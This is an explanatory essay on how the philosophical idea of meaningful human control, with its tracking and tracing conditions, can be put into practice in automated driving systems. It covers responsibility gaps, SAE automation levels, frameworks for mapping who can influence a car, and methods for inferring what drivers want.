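# Implementing meaningful human control in automated driving systems: technical and design difficulties

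## What meaningful human control asks of an automated car

A machine is under meaningful human control when it acts on human reasons and its actions can be traced to people able to answer for them. In road traffic, the machine is an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do part or all of the driving, from adaptive cruise control to a driverless shuttle. Having a person steer is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

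The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate on autonomous weapons. The phrase first appeared in a 2013 report by the British organisation Article 36, according to Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*. Campaigners and many governments wanted humans, rather than algorithms, to remain in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then worked out what such control would consist of, and ended by applying their answer to cars.

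Cars raise the same worry about responsibility. In 2016 a driver died in a car running in autonomous mode because the system mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) calls the general problem a responsibility gap, meaning that when something bad happens, it is unclear who was supposed to prevent it and who must answer for it. The paper distinguishes four such gaps. There may be nobody who deserves the blame, nobody who can explain the system's behaviour to others, or no public official who can account for it in public. In the fourth, the people with duties towards the system may be unable to carry them out. Designers can do most about this fourth gap because it exists before any crash.

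### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if the decision process behind it responds to strong reasons for and against acting and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger but cannot leave the house fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the decision process and turn the two tests into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

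Tracking is the condition that the system be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Responsiveness has a strict sense here, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it covers situations that have not happened. What the car detects must depend on what is there, so that it would detect a cyclist if, and only if, one were ahead. Its behaviour must also depend on people's reasons. The car hangs back or gives the cyclist room because people want the cyclist unhurt, and it would behave differently if their reasons changed. A good record does not prove that either dependence exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but relied on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

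A car meets the tracking condition for cyclists if it waits behind one on a narrow road, would pass one on a wide, empty road, and would behave the same way in rain or low sun. The car in the 2016 crash did not meet the condition. Everyone concerned had the same overwhelming reason not to hit the truck, but the car did not respond to that reason because its model of the road did not include the truck.

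The definition requires that the reasons be human but doesn't specify whose they should be. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose all of the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions between road users, but possibly not one driver's private reading of them. A later tool, the proximity scale of reasons, orders the candidates from a driver's momentary intention to a society's values. A car that carries out a bad plan as intended can still be under meaningful human control. Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the car. If a vehicle can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, a separate lane means it doesn't have to.

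Tracing requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of its use. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is called tracing because responsibility can be traced back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for it, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive afterward.

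Tracing requires at least one person to have both kinds of understanding. A driver meets this condition if they have learned that the lane-keeping function loses worn markings and accept that correcting the car when it drifts is their job. If the engineers know about the worn markings but assume that drivers will cope, while the driver accepts responsibility but believes the car sees everything, then nobody has both kinds of understanding. The result is a responsibility gap, even though no one has acted in bad faith. Something close to this may already be common. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a focus group of eleven Dutch driving examiners who complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that buyers understand the assistance functions in their cars. The group was small, but driving examiners are well placed to notice this problem.

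### What each level of automation expects of the person

The tasks of the person in the driver's seat vary greatly with the feature that is switched on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for these differences and defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Name | What the person must do while the feature is on |
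|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive and supervise, while the car handles either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervise constantly, while the car handles both steering and speed, and correct it without waiting for an alert |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Stay able to drive, and take over on request or after an obvious failure |
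| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within set conditions; the car brings itself to a safer state if it must |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

(SAE International reserves "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5. Writers on meaningful human control use it for the lower levels as well.)

The person's task changes in kind between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 driver has to watch the road and the automation and notice problems without being prompted, while a level 3 user only has to be receptive. SAE International compares this to becoming aware of a fire alarm without having been monitoring it.

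The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic for which engineers designed the feature. SAE International gives the example of a feature designed to work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A car can reach the edge of its domain quickly. In another SAE example, a level 3 motorway feature needs visible lane lines. Over a short worn stretch it can use other cues, such as a digital map or the vehicle in front, but when the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

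Each level describes the role that the designers expect a person to play. SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road at level 1 still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". Tracing depends on whether an ordinary person can fill the role, which the taxonomy does not establish because the committee meant it to be descriptive. Santoni de Sio and colleagues compared the skills each level demands with the skills drivers have, and found a critical gap around level 3.

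### Two engineering duties, and what they leave out

Tracking requires engineers to build a car that represents what people want, because its behaviour can vary with a reason only if something in the car represents that reason. This could be a speed limit that a programmer entered years ago or an estimate, from sensor data, that the pedestrian at the kerb means to cross. Tracing requires people to understand the system's abilities, so they must be able to see the car's status, including what it is doing and what it cannot do.

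An engineer can fulfil both duties and still meet neither condition. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that waits until the last second to alert the driver to a danger. The driver may then see the danger, notice that the automation is not braking and know that braking is their job, but have no time to do it. Similarly, the software may correctly register that everyone wants the car to stop before the junction when ice makes stopping impossible. A display also does little for the moral half of tracing, which is the driver's acceptance that they would be responsible for a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest training and licensing for that.

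Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore ask for more than information. They propose four properties that a system of people and machines should have, and they illustrate them with an imagined car that will sound familiar. It can complete a whole trip unaided, and the manufacturer's advertising dwells on this. The driver may let go of the wheel but must supervise at all times. The car does not check whether the driver is doing so, and if it needs help it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm. (They call it conditionally automated, but a duty of constant supervision would make it level 2 in SAE International's terms.)

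The property that affects design most is that humans and machine have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system, its surroundings and each other's limits. In the classic failure, the driver believes that the car has control, while the car's software operates as if the driver has it. More data on each side would not necessarily help, because each representation might look reasonable alone and the fault is that the two don't match. Designers also have to decide how detailed the representations should be, such as whether the car needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also the person's age, goals and intentions. Someone also has to check the software's assumptions about human behaviour against real people.

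Another property concerns power. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues, which one can write as

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for things they have authority over. The driver of the imagined car has full authority, because the pedals and steering wheel override the automation. But long periods of idle supervision reduce the driver's attention and eventually their skill, so they become less able to use that authority while remaining just as responsible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the driver's position using the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which means a position where a person takes the blame for what they could not control.

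One of the remaining two properties is that the system should have an explicit moral operational design domain, which specifies the conditions under which the car ought to drive as well as those under which it can. For example, a car may be able to cut through a residential street to save its passenger three minutes, but somebody has to decide beforehand how to weigh the passenger's time against the residents' safety. The other property is that there should be explicit links between what the machine does and what people decided. Whoever makes a morally significant design choice should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it, which requires logging those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the 2018 tracing condition.

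The thirteen authors, from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, derived the four properties from tracking and tracing through structured brainstorming. They did not build a car with these properties and compare it with one without them, so the list is best read as a guide to where problems may occur.

### Why a person in the loop may not be in control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the common shortcut of keeping a human "in the loop", with some step that only a person can take, is insufficient. The person may influence a part of the process other than the one that matters, or may lack the information, options or psychological capacity to respond well. Their usual example, from the weapons literature, is an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a United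 States delegation to international talks that made the same point about its own country's weapons. The delegation held that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) gives the usual causes: operators see only part of the situation, have little time, are biased by how information is presented, and tend to accept passively what an automated system proposes. A driver using level 2 automation on a quiet motorway is exposed to all four.

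But people outside the loop can have a good deal of control. An engineer who sets the following distance, or a regulator who forbids the use of a feature in fog, affects how thousands of cars drive. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in the machine's performance. By 2018, American federal guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed that a human driver was necessary, so it relied on indirect control.

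Control of this sort therefore comes in degrees. Several people may each have some of it, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues call it "not binary". A scoring table called the evaluation cascade is meant to measure the tracing half. A higher SAE level need not mean less control. A level 4 shuttle on a segregated lane, run by a company that knows its limits and accepts liability for them, could well score above a level 2 car whose owner believes advertising that overstates its abilities. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that how much control is enough lies outside the theory and depends on further philosophical, cultural and social judgments.

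### Is the concept too vague, and would certification do better?

An engineer may reasonably object that nobody can build to a requirement that leaves open whose reasons count, which reasons, and how much responsiveness is enough. The complaint is old, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024) reports a more specific criticism, that tracking conflates two kinds of reason: the mental states that move people and the facts that count for or against an action. Suppose a driver wants to overtake but has not seen an oncoming car. Requiring the automated car to be responsive to human reasons does not settle whether it should respond to the driver's wish or to the fact that another car is coming.

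In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) responds to the general charge with nine principles and a framework for any autonomous system. The framework has three layers. The inner layer contains the machine, its user and any remote supervisor; the middle layer contains the designers, those who train users, and the physical environment; and the outer layer contains regulators, government and society. A design team works through the layers, identifies who can influence the machine and how, checks whether those people have the knowledge and ability to do so, and plans for backups and for updates after release.

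This is a fair answer for tracing, because a team that follows it will find out whether anyone in the chain both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it. It is a much weaker answer for tracking. Calvert concedes that this condition is "more difficult to capture" and that the technical design that would make a machine follow human reasons is outside the paper's scope. The answer helps an engineer decide whom to involve, but not how the car should weigh a cyclist's wish for room against a passenger's hurry.

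The other objection is that human control is the wrong goal. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the concept is "ill-defined" and possibly a red herring, because people under time pressure are poor controllers. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two American helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Humans were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. Cummings proposed that people instead certify machines by proving, before deployment, that they outperform humans at the task, and that makers and buyers be held to that proof. Cummings acknowledged that nobody had solved this kind of certification for weapons or driverless cars,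 since engineers could not predict when a vision algorithm would misidentify an object.

Calvert replies that certification is already part of meaningful human control, because whoever certifies the car becomes one of the knowledgeable humans whom tracing requires. This seems right but incomplete. Cummings's evidence counts against relying on operators who must decide in the moment, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required. But the two approaches can still give different results on tracking. A car might have fewer crashes than human drivers and still fail to respond to reasons that matter to the people around it, and certification would catch this only if the test covered those reasons. Tracing also requires the certifier to understand the system's capabilities, which is impossible without a method for finding its errors. Calvert grants that both this method and the standard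 a machine should have to reach remain open questions.

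## Listing the components and the people who can influence them

Designers need to know what a car's behaviour depends on before they can make it act on people's reasons and let people see its limits. Some of those things are outside the car. For example, a camera may fail to detect a worn lane marking, and the person who could have the road repainted doesn't work for the manufacturer. The first task is therefore to list the parts of the wider driving system (the automated driving system, the driver, other people, the road and the surroundings) and note who can influence each one.

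Leaving a component or a person off the list can be deadly. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Sensors connected with a new automatic control system were faulty, and the pilots, who did not know the system was on board, did not manage to intervene. Listing that system and asking who needed to know about it would have identified the pilots first.

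### The core components

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) made an inventory of this kind for cars in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*. They divided the system into core components, the parts that the driving task depends on, and concentrated on the vehicle and the driver. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the full taxonomy has four categories: vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment. *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) lists the main components of each category for city traffic.

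The vehicle category includes sensors that measure the car itself, such as the speedometer, and sensors that detect its surroundings, such as radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. It also includes the pedals, steering wheel and gears, automated functions such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, and information received from other vehicles and the road. Calvert and Mecacci leave out the engine and drivetrain because they assume these work.

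The driver category includes the driver's state (stressed, inattentive, distracted), perception, and thinking, which covers goals, plans, reasons and moral understanding. The taxonomy therefore treats a person's attention as a component in the same sense as a radar. This is useful because an engineer who relies on a driver's attention ought to know its limits and how it fails, just as they would have to for a radar.

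Infrastructure covers the shape of the road, the layout of junctions, sensors in or beside the road, and traffic signals, some of which exchange data with cars. The environment covers the type of area and the weather. Calvert and Mecacci also include cyclists in the environment, as additional actors in traffic. Other cars don't need their own category because each is another vehicle with another driver.

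A team needs to define "driver" before it can fill in that category. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* compares national and international rules and shows how widely their definitions differ. A United Nations regulation on automated driving defines the driver as a human. In 2016 the American road safety agency, interpreting its rules for a Google vehicle, treated the self-driving system as the driver. SAE International distinguishes drivers in the car, remote drivers, and users who must be ready to take over. A team that uses the wrong definition could overlook the remote driver, or list software where tracing requires a person.

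### The proximity scale of reasons

A list of components doesn't include the reasons the components should serve. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, propose a way to order those reasons and the people who hold them. They began with John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic planning (deciding to go home), tactical manoeuvring (deciding to overtake) and operational control (turning the wheel). But Michon's model covers only one driver's mental processes.

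Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combined it with work by philosophers of action, who had observed that a single act usually has several true explanations. A car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, but also because the driver is going home and wants an early night before work. Each explanation is broader than the last, and the series can extend beyond the driver, since laws and shared values also explain why cars move as they do.

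The resulting proximity scale runs from immediate intentions, such as braking or changing lanes, at the proximal end, through plans, such as driving home, to norms and values at the distal end. Drivers typically hold the intentions and plans, governments express norms through law, and society holds the values. A reason's place on the scale depends on time, because a proximal reason comes shortly before the behaviour, and on complexity, because a distal reason affects the car only through simpler, nearer ones.

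How proximal a reason is depends only on its position relative to other reasons. If somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars around a crater, the command takes about 14 minutes to arrive, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason because no other reason is closer to the manoeuvre.

The scale makes it possible to describe the fatal 2016 crash with the truck more precisely. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It did not respond to his more distal reason, which was to arrive alive. It failed to detect the truck, and earlier, when he did not react to repeated warnings, it had no fallback such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes bring more meaningful human control, provided that it makes the car respond better to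 distal reasons like this one.

They also sketch how software might use the scale to settle conflicts, with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a tired driver called John who comes across a wrecked car and wants to drive on. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. They don't recommend this policy. A different algorithm could favour the driver's freedom, and they leave the choice to public debate. The scale shows only how distal each reason is, and somebody still has to decide which should prevail.

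### Adding the vehicle and the road

The proximity scale contains people and their reasons, while the taxonomy also contains cameras and traffic lights. Calvert and colleagues combined the two in their Integrated System Proximity framework. It has three rows, for humans, vehicle and infrastructure, and each runs from distal to proximal. Each row is divided into reasons and the "system control components" that act on them.

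The row for humans adds designers and policymakers to the proximity scale. In the vehicle row, the distal reasons are in the operational design domain and vehicle law. The more proximal ones are in the targets and limits that programmers give the control software. The control components range from the main driving software and incoming messages at the distal end to driver assistance functions and the display at the proximal end.

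In the infrastructure row, the distal reasons are in road design and in the Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving levels, which grade how well a road suits automated vehicles. The distal control components include traffic management centres, and the proximal ones include signals, signs and markings.

Cars and roads have no reasons of their own, so every reason in the lower two rows comes from a person. In a white paper for practitioners, Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, give the example of a car whose sensors work poorly at twilight. Society's wish that nobody come to harm is at the distal end of the human row. A designer builds this wish into the vehicle row by limiting the operational design domain to sufficient daylight, and lawmakers can support this by prohibiting use of the automation outside its domain. A team can therefore check whether and where somebody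 has built each human reason into the car or the road.

Calvert and colleagues admit that the placement of some components is "open to discussion". For example, they class the main driving software as distal, since engineers program nearly all of it in advance, but a second diagram in the same chapter shows it as a proximal agent alongside the human driver. They add that the exact positions are not critical, because the scale is meant to give the framework structure. That is fair if a team uses the framework as a checklist. But the positions of reasons would matter a great deal under a policy like the two rules above, where the more distal reason takes priority. An engineer who wants to set priorities this way would need a better-founded ordering than the framework provides.

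### The mapping procedure

Calvert's 2025 framework arranges everything around the machine in three layers, and Calvert also gives an order for filling in the framework. The steps for a car are as follows.

1. Identify the subsystems and mark each as proximal or distal. Technical subsystems are mostly proximal and government is distal.
2. Describe the proximal process. List the people and machines that can operate the car directly, and judge how well each can control it and whether each can improve with experience. Calvert recommends a separate diagram for this step.
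3. Describe the distal process. List those who can influence the car during its design, evaluation or use. Ask how much influence each has and whether they could realistically change the car or its users later.
4. Draw the tracing chain. Follow control from each person to the car, check that person's knowledge and ability, and decide where the system needs a backup. Training or a licence can serve as evidence of ability.
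5. Draw the tracking links. State whose reasons the car should follow, and give those people a part in its design and later evaluation.

The order makes sense for tracing, because nobody can check the knowledge of a person who isn't yet on the list. It is less convincing for tracking, because reasons come last, after the team has decided what the system consists of. In their white paper, Calvert and colleagues suggest starting with reasons instead. Governments, manufacturers and organisations that represent drivers first ask which human reasons matter most, now and in one, two or five years, and which of them already appear in policy documents. They then fill in the vehicle and infrastructure rows and look for gaps, such as a reason that is included in the law but not in any control system. Finally, they go through "what if" scenarios and ask who would be responsible in each. A team could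 reasonably start with these questions and then follow the five steps, since Calvert offers the procedure as guidance and warns against following it blindly.

### A car behind a cyclist

Overtaking a cyclist has become the standard example in this literature. *CARE-Drive* (2026) traces one version to a real drive. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving Beta came up behind a cyclist on a fairly narrow two-way road, where double solid yellow lines prohibited crossing into the opposite lane. It stayed behind the cyclist for a long time.

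Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented a similar scenario to 18 experts on automated vehicles. Their scenario adds a passenger who has an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The cyclist is riding at half that speed. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

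An earlier version, by Calvert and Mecacci, does not prohibit crossing the centre line. A level 4 car has a desired speed of 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h), while the cyclist rides at 4 (about 14 km/h). The lane is 1.2 metres wider than the car and cyclist combined. The cyclist normally rides half a metre from the kerb, which leaves about 0.7 metres for the gaps on either side of a car that stays in its lane. The cyclist also sways from side to side, partly at random, which the car cannot predict. The car must decide when to pass, and it does not change that decision once it has started.

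Three parties have a stake in the manoeuvre, according to Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*. The cyclist wants space and does not want a car close behind for long. The driver wants to arrive quickly. The policymaker wants cars to obey the rules, which here means staying in their lane. (Their framework goes on to score the car's behaviour against each of these wishes.)

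The following table applies the four Delft categories to the version with the solid lines. It assumes a level 2 car.

| Component | Human wishes it must reflect | What it must show | To whom | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and radar (vehicle) | The cyclist's wish for safety, including while swaying | Whether the car has detected the cyclist | Driver | Manufacturer and suppliers |
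| Driving software (vehicle) | The cyclist's wish for space, the driver's wish to be on time, the policymaker's wish for lane discipline | Whether the car will wait or pass, and why | Driver; for the manoeuvre itself, also the cyclist and oncoming traffic | Manufacturer, within regulators' limits |
| Wheel, pedals and display (vehicle) | The driver's immediate intention, such as to brake | Which functions are on and what the driver must do | Driver | Manufacturer, regulators |
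| Attention and knowledge (driver) | The cyclist's and policymaker's wishes as well as the driver's own | That the driver is watching and able to act | Car | Driver, instructors, licensing authority |
| Lane width and centre lines (infrastructure) | The road authority's wish to keep cars safely apart | Where crossing is illegal | Car, driver, cyclist | Road authority |
| Traffic management centre (infrastructure) | The road authority's wishes in exceptional cases | Whether the car may cross this time | Car, driver | Road authority |
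| Cyclist (environment) | The cyclist's own | Position, and any intention to move out | Car, driver | Cyclist |
| Light and weather (environment) | None | Nothing; the car must measure visibility itself | Not applicable | Nobody, but the manufacturer can exclude bad conditions from the operational design domain |

The row for the centre lines shows much of the difficulty. The road authority had a reason for painting them, but the car's cameras detect only the paint. When the opposite lane is empty, crossing briefly might not defeat the authority's purpose, and a human driver might judge that it wouldn't. Better cameras would not give the car this judgement. For the car to cross, either the manufacturer must program an exception with the regulator's consent, or somebody with authority over the road must give permission.

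In their white paper, Calvert and colleagues describe this kind of permission for a car stuck behind double-parked vehicles. The car will not cross the solid line on its own, so the traffic management centre allows it to do so in that one situation. A cyclist would be a harder case because, unlike parked cars, the cyclist keeps moving while an operator looks at the scene, and the opposite lane may not stay empty.

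Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, the car would wait, as the Tesla did, because the law is more distal than the driver's plan to be on time. It is less clear what the rules imply for the cyclist. The human row of the Integrated System Proximity framework lists society, designers, policymakers, law enforcement, drivers and passengers, but not people outside the car who share the road. If the cyclist's wish not to be followed closely counts as proximal, the law still takes priority and the car stays behind. The car could drop back, which would serve the cyclist without breaking the law, but only if the cyclist's wish is on the list. The table shows a similar imbalance of power, since the cyclist has a stake in most rows but can change only their own riding.

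Nobody in a level 4 car has to supervise it, so the driver's row no longer describes a duty. The team still has to find a knowledgeable and responsible person elsewhere, perhaps at the manufacturer or in a remote control room.

### Where to draw the boundary

An inventory containing only the car and its driver would omit the road authority, the only party in the cyclist example that can change the lines. Calvert similarly criticises a framework for autonomous weapons for concentrating on the operator when many other people can influence the weapon. Remote supervisors are especially easy to overlook. They are far from the car but can affect its behaviour directly, so Calvert puts them on the border between proximal and distal and counts them as proximal agents.

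A wide boundary can include too much to model. Santoni de Sio and colleagues define the system as everything that surrounds automated driving, including policymakers and traffic regulations. Calvert and Mecacci agree that the whole traffic system matters, but they call it "vastly expansive and enormously complicated" and don't try to capture all of it. When they extended their framework, they ran into cross-connections and unproven theories. For their cyclist simulation, they kept two reasons, safety and a short journey, and left out norms, moral standards and law. This made the simulation possible, but their car could never face the Tesla's dilemma because the prohibition on crossing was outside the boundary.

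Even analyses centred on the vehicle are becoming hard to manage. In a thesis on the safety of automated driving, Monkhouse reports that a workshop on current practice identified the growing size and complexity of safety analyses as a challenge, and also identified a need to think of the vehicle as a system of systems.

A sensible compromise is to draw the boundary separately for each driving situation. The team lists everyone who could change what happens in that situation and records whatever it leaves out as an assumption. Calvert and Mecacci, for example, specified no disruptive rain or wind. Society's values can then be included through the laws and design limits that express them, so nobody has to model society itself. The weakness is that somebody has to notice when an assumption stops being true.

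Engineers can also make the system smaller by separating it from other traffic. Fully automated metros ran in 42 cities in 2018, on physically separate tracks, with staff monitoring them from central control rooms. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident on these lines caused primarily by a failure of the automation, although systematic data on minor mishaps are limited. Because the track keeps cyclists out, a metro designer can leave them off the list of components, where they would belong if the vehicle shared a city street with no separate cycle lane.

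## Finding out what drivers and other road users want

Once a design team has listed the people whose wishes count, the car still needs a way to detect what they want. Sensors can measure how far a driver turns the wheel, but not why. Drivers can make the same turn for different reasons, and the reason matters when circumstances change. If roadworks close a motorway exit, a driver who was going home will accept the next exit, but a driver who wanted the petrol station at the closed one won't.

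Drivers often have no detailed wishes to discover. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that someone who just wants to get home rarely commits to a route or an average speed, let alone to how hard the car should brake at each turn. Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), defines reasons as the considerations that justify an action. These may differ from what the driver has in mind, so even knowing exactly what a driver wants would not be enough to identify them.

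Engineers therefore have to use indirect methods. The following table compares five of them at the three levels of Michon's model: strategic (where to go), tactical (which manoeuvre to make) and operational (how to move the wheel and pedals).

| Method | Strategic | Tactical | Operational | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and settings | Destination | General habits, such as how often to change lanes | Braking, steering, chosen speed | Settings are coarse and stay on after the reason for them has gone |
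| Corrections at the wheel or pedals | Almost nothing | When to slow for a curve or a new speed limit | Preferred speed or position at that spot | People correct late and too strongly, and give no reason |
| Inference from past driving | Little beyond usual trips | Habits in overtaking and merging | Usual acceleration and braking | The car copies habits that the driver may not want it to have |
| Spoken instructions | "I'm late for work" | "Overtake when you can" | Very little, because speech is too slow | Software has to guess what the speaker would give up |
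| Interviews and surveys before design | Goals and values, including those of people outside the car | Judgements about described situations | Little, because people rarely think about it | Answers depend on who is asked and how |

### Commands and corrections

Direct commands are the most reliable way to find out what drivers want when a command can express it. Typing a destination expresses a strategic wish, and pressing the brake expresses an operational one. Tactical wishes are harder to express, since a driver cannot use the pedals to say "pass this cyclist, but leave plenty of room". Preset modes such as "sport" and "comfort" let drivers express some of these wishes. But Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Drive My Way* that these modes miss subtle and changing preferences and cannot respond to a remark like "I'm tired".

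Some cars also don't retain drivers' corrections. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) worked with a level 1 function that uses map data to set the speed for curves, roundabouts and changes of speed limit. A driver can add 5 km/h to this speed, but the function cancels the addition at the next change of limit. It also doesn't store corrections, so the driver has to repeat them on every trip.

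The researchers, most of them at Porsche, wanted the function to learn from these corrections. In an earlier study on real roads, drivers had noted why they intervened. Most often they preferred a different speed for reasons unrelated to other traffic. They also intervened consistently at particular places, such as a few curves on their commute, but not at similar places elsewhere, so a general "sporty" setting would have been the wrong solution.

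Copying the corrections would also have been wrong. One driver pressed the accelerator four times while the function slowed for two successive lower speed limits, and said afterwards that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. Repeating those four bursts of acceleration would not achieve that. Schwager and colleagues' algorithm approximates what the driver wanted when making a correction as follows.

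1. It stretches the correction backwards by half its length, up to the distance covered in three seconds, because people react late. A correction that lasted 40 metres now begins 20 metres earlier.
2. It averages the corrected speed with the function's own speed, because people overreact. If the function chose 50 km/h and the driver went at 60, the result is 55.
3. It smooths the resulting speeds and uses them on the next drive along the same route, when the driver can correct them again.

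Forty-three people tried the system in a simulator, driving the same route several times. They were significantly more satisfied with it than with the version that did not learn, and they intervened significantly less often. The participants all used driver assistance regularly and were recruited within one organisation, so they may have been more willing than most people to train a car.

The example of the four presses also shows a limit of learning from corrections. The original function reaches each lower speed exactly at the sign. A car that slows both later and more smoothly will almost inevitably pass the sign too fast, so part of what this driver wanted was to break the speed limit.

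Corrections at the steering wheel are similarly ambiguous. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment on traded control, where one party drives at a time, and shared control, where driver and automation both apply force to the wheel. The more the driver's and the automation's steering forces conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Some said the car seemed to be taking control away when it steered against their intention. A car can measure such a conflict and treat it as a sign of disagreement, but the force alone does not show whether the driver has seen a hazard or just prefers to keep further left.

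### Why copying a driver can miss the reason

Engineers can infer what drivers want from their past driving, which requires no effort from the driver. They record someone driving manually and fit a model that imitates them. This assumes that people want the car to drive as they do. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies that support the assumption and two in which all drivers preferred the automation to be more defensive. Most research on personalisation doesn't help settle the matter, because it measures how closely a model copies the driver and not whether the driver likes the result.

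Drivers' behaviour also does not necessarily match their intentions, according to preliminary results reported by Santoni de Sio and colleagues. Suppose a driver means to give cyclists plenty of room but passes one closely because a van is tailgating. A model trained on that drive learns the close pass but has no record of the intention, so it may pass other cyclists just as closely when there is no van. Santoni de Sio and colleagues ask why automation should meet the tracking condition if human drivers do not. The answer is probably that tracking concerns people's reasons, and engineers have no duty to reproduce people's lapses.

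Even when drivers do what they intend, a recording of their behaviour can be consistent with several reasons for it. A driver who stays behind a cyclist may be obeying a solid line, worrying about oncoming traffic, or in no hurry. Where the line ends, a driver who was obeying it will probably pass, one worried about oncoming traffic will wait for a clear view, and one in no hurry may not pass at all. A model trained only on recordings of drivers waiting behind the cyclist has no basis for predicting which of these will happen.

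### Spoken instructions

Drivers' own words can supply some information that recordings of their driving lack, and Wang and colleagues' system uses both. Thirty drivers answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive 20 simulated scenarios, including overtaking, merging, junctions and pedestrian crossings. The researchers used these data to train a numerical summary of each person's driving style. Training makes the representations of a driver's answers and driving similar to each other and different from those of other drivers. The driving software receives this summary along with camera images, the route and any instruction.

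The researchers wrote nine one-sentence instructions per scenario, covering three driving styles at three degrees of directness. A large language model reads an instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes how much weight to give safety, efficiency and comfort. It also proposes a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car may be from a crash if nothing changes.

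In simulated tests, the system adapted to instructions better while maintaining safety, and people could recognise individual drivers' styles in its behaviour. This is good evidence that the system learned the styles, but weaker evidence that it learned what the drivers wanted, since people can recognise a habit they would rather not have. Another problem is that the design makes the minimum time to collision depend on the instruction, so telling the system "I'm late for work" could reduce a margin that protects a cyclist, who has no say in the instruction.

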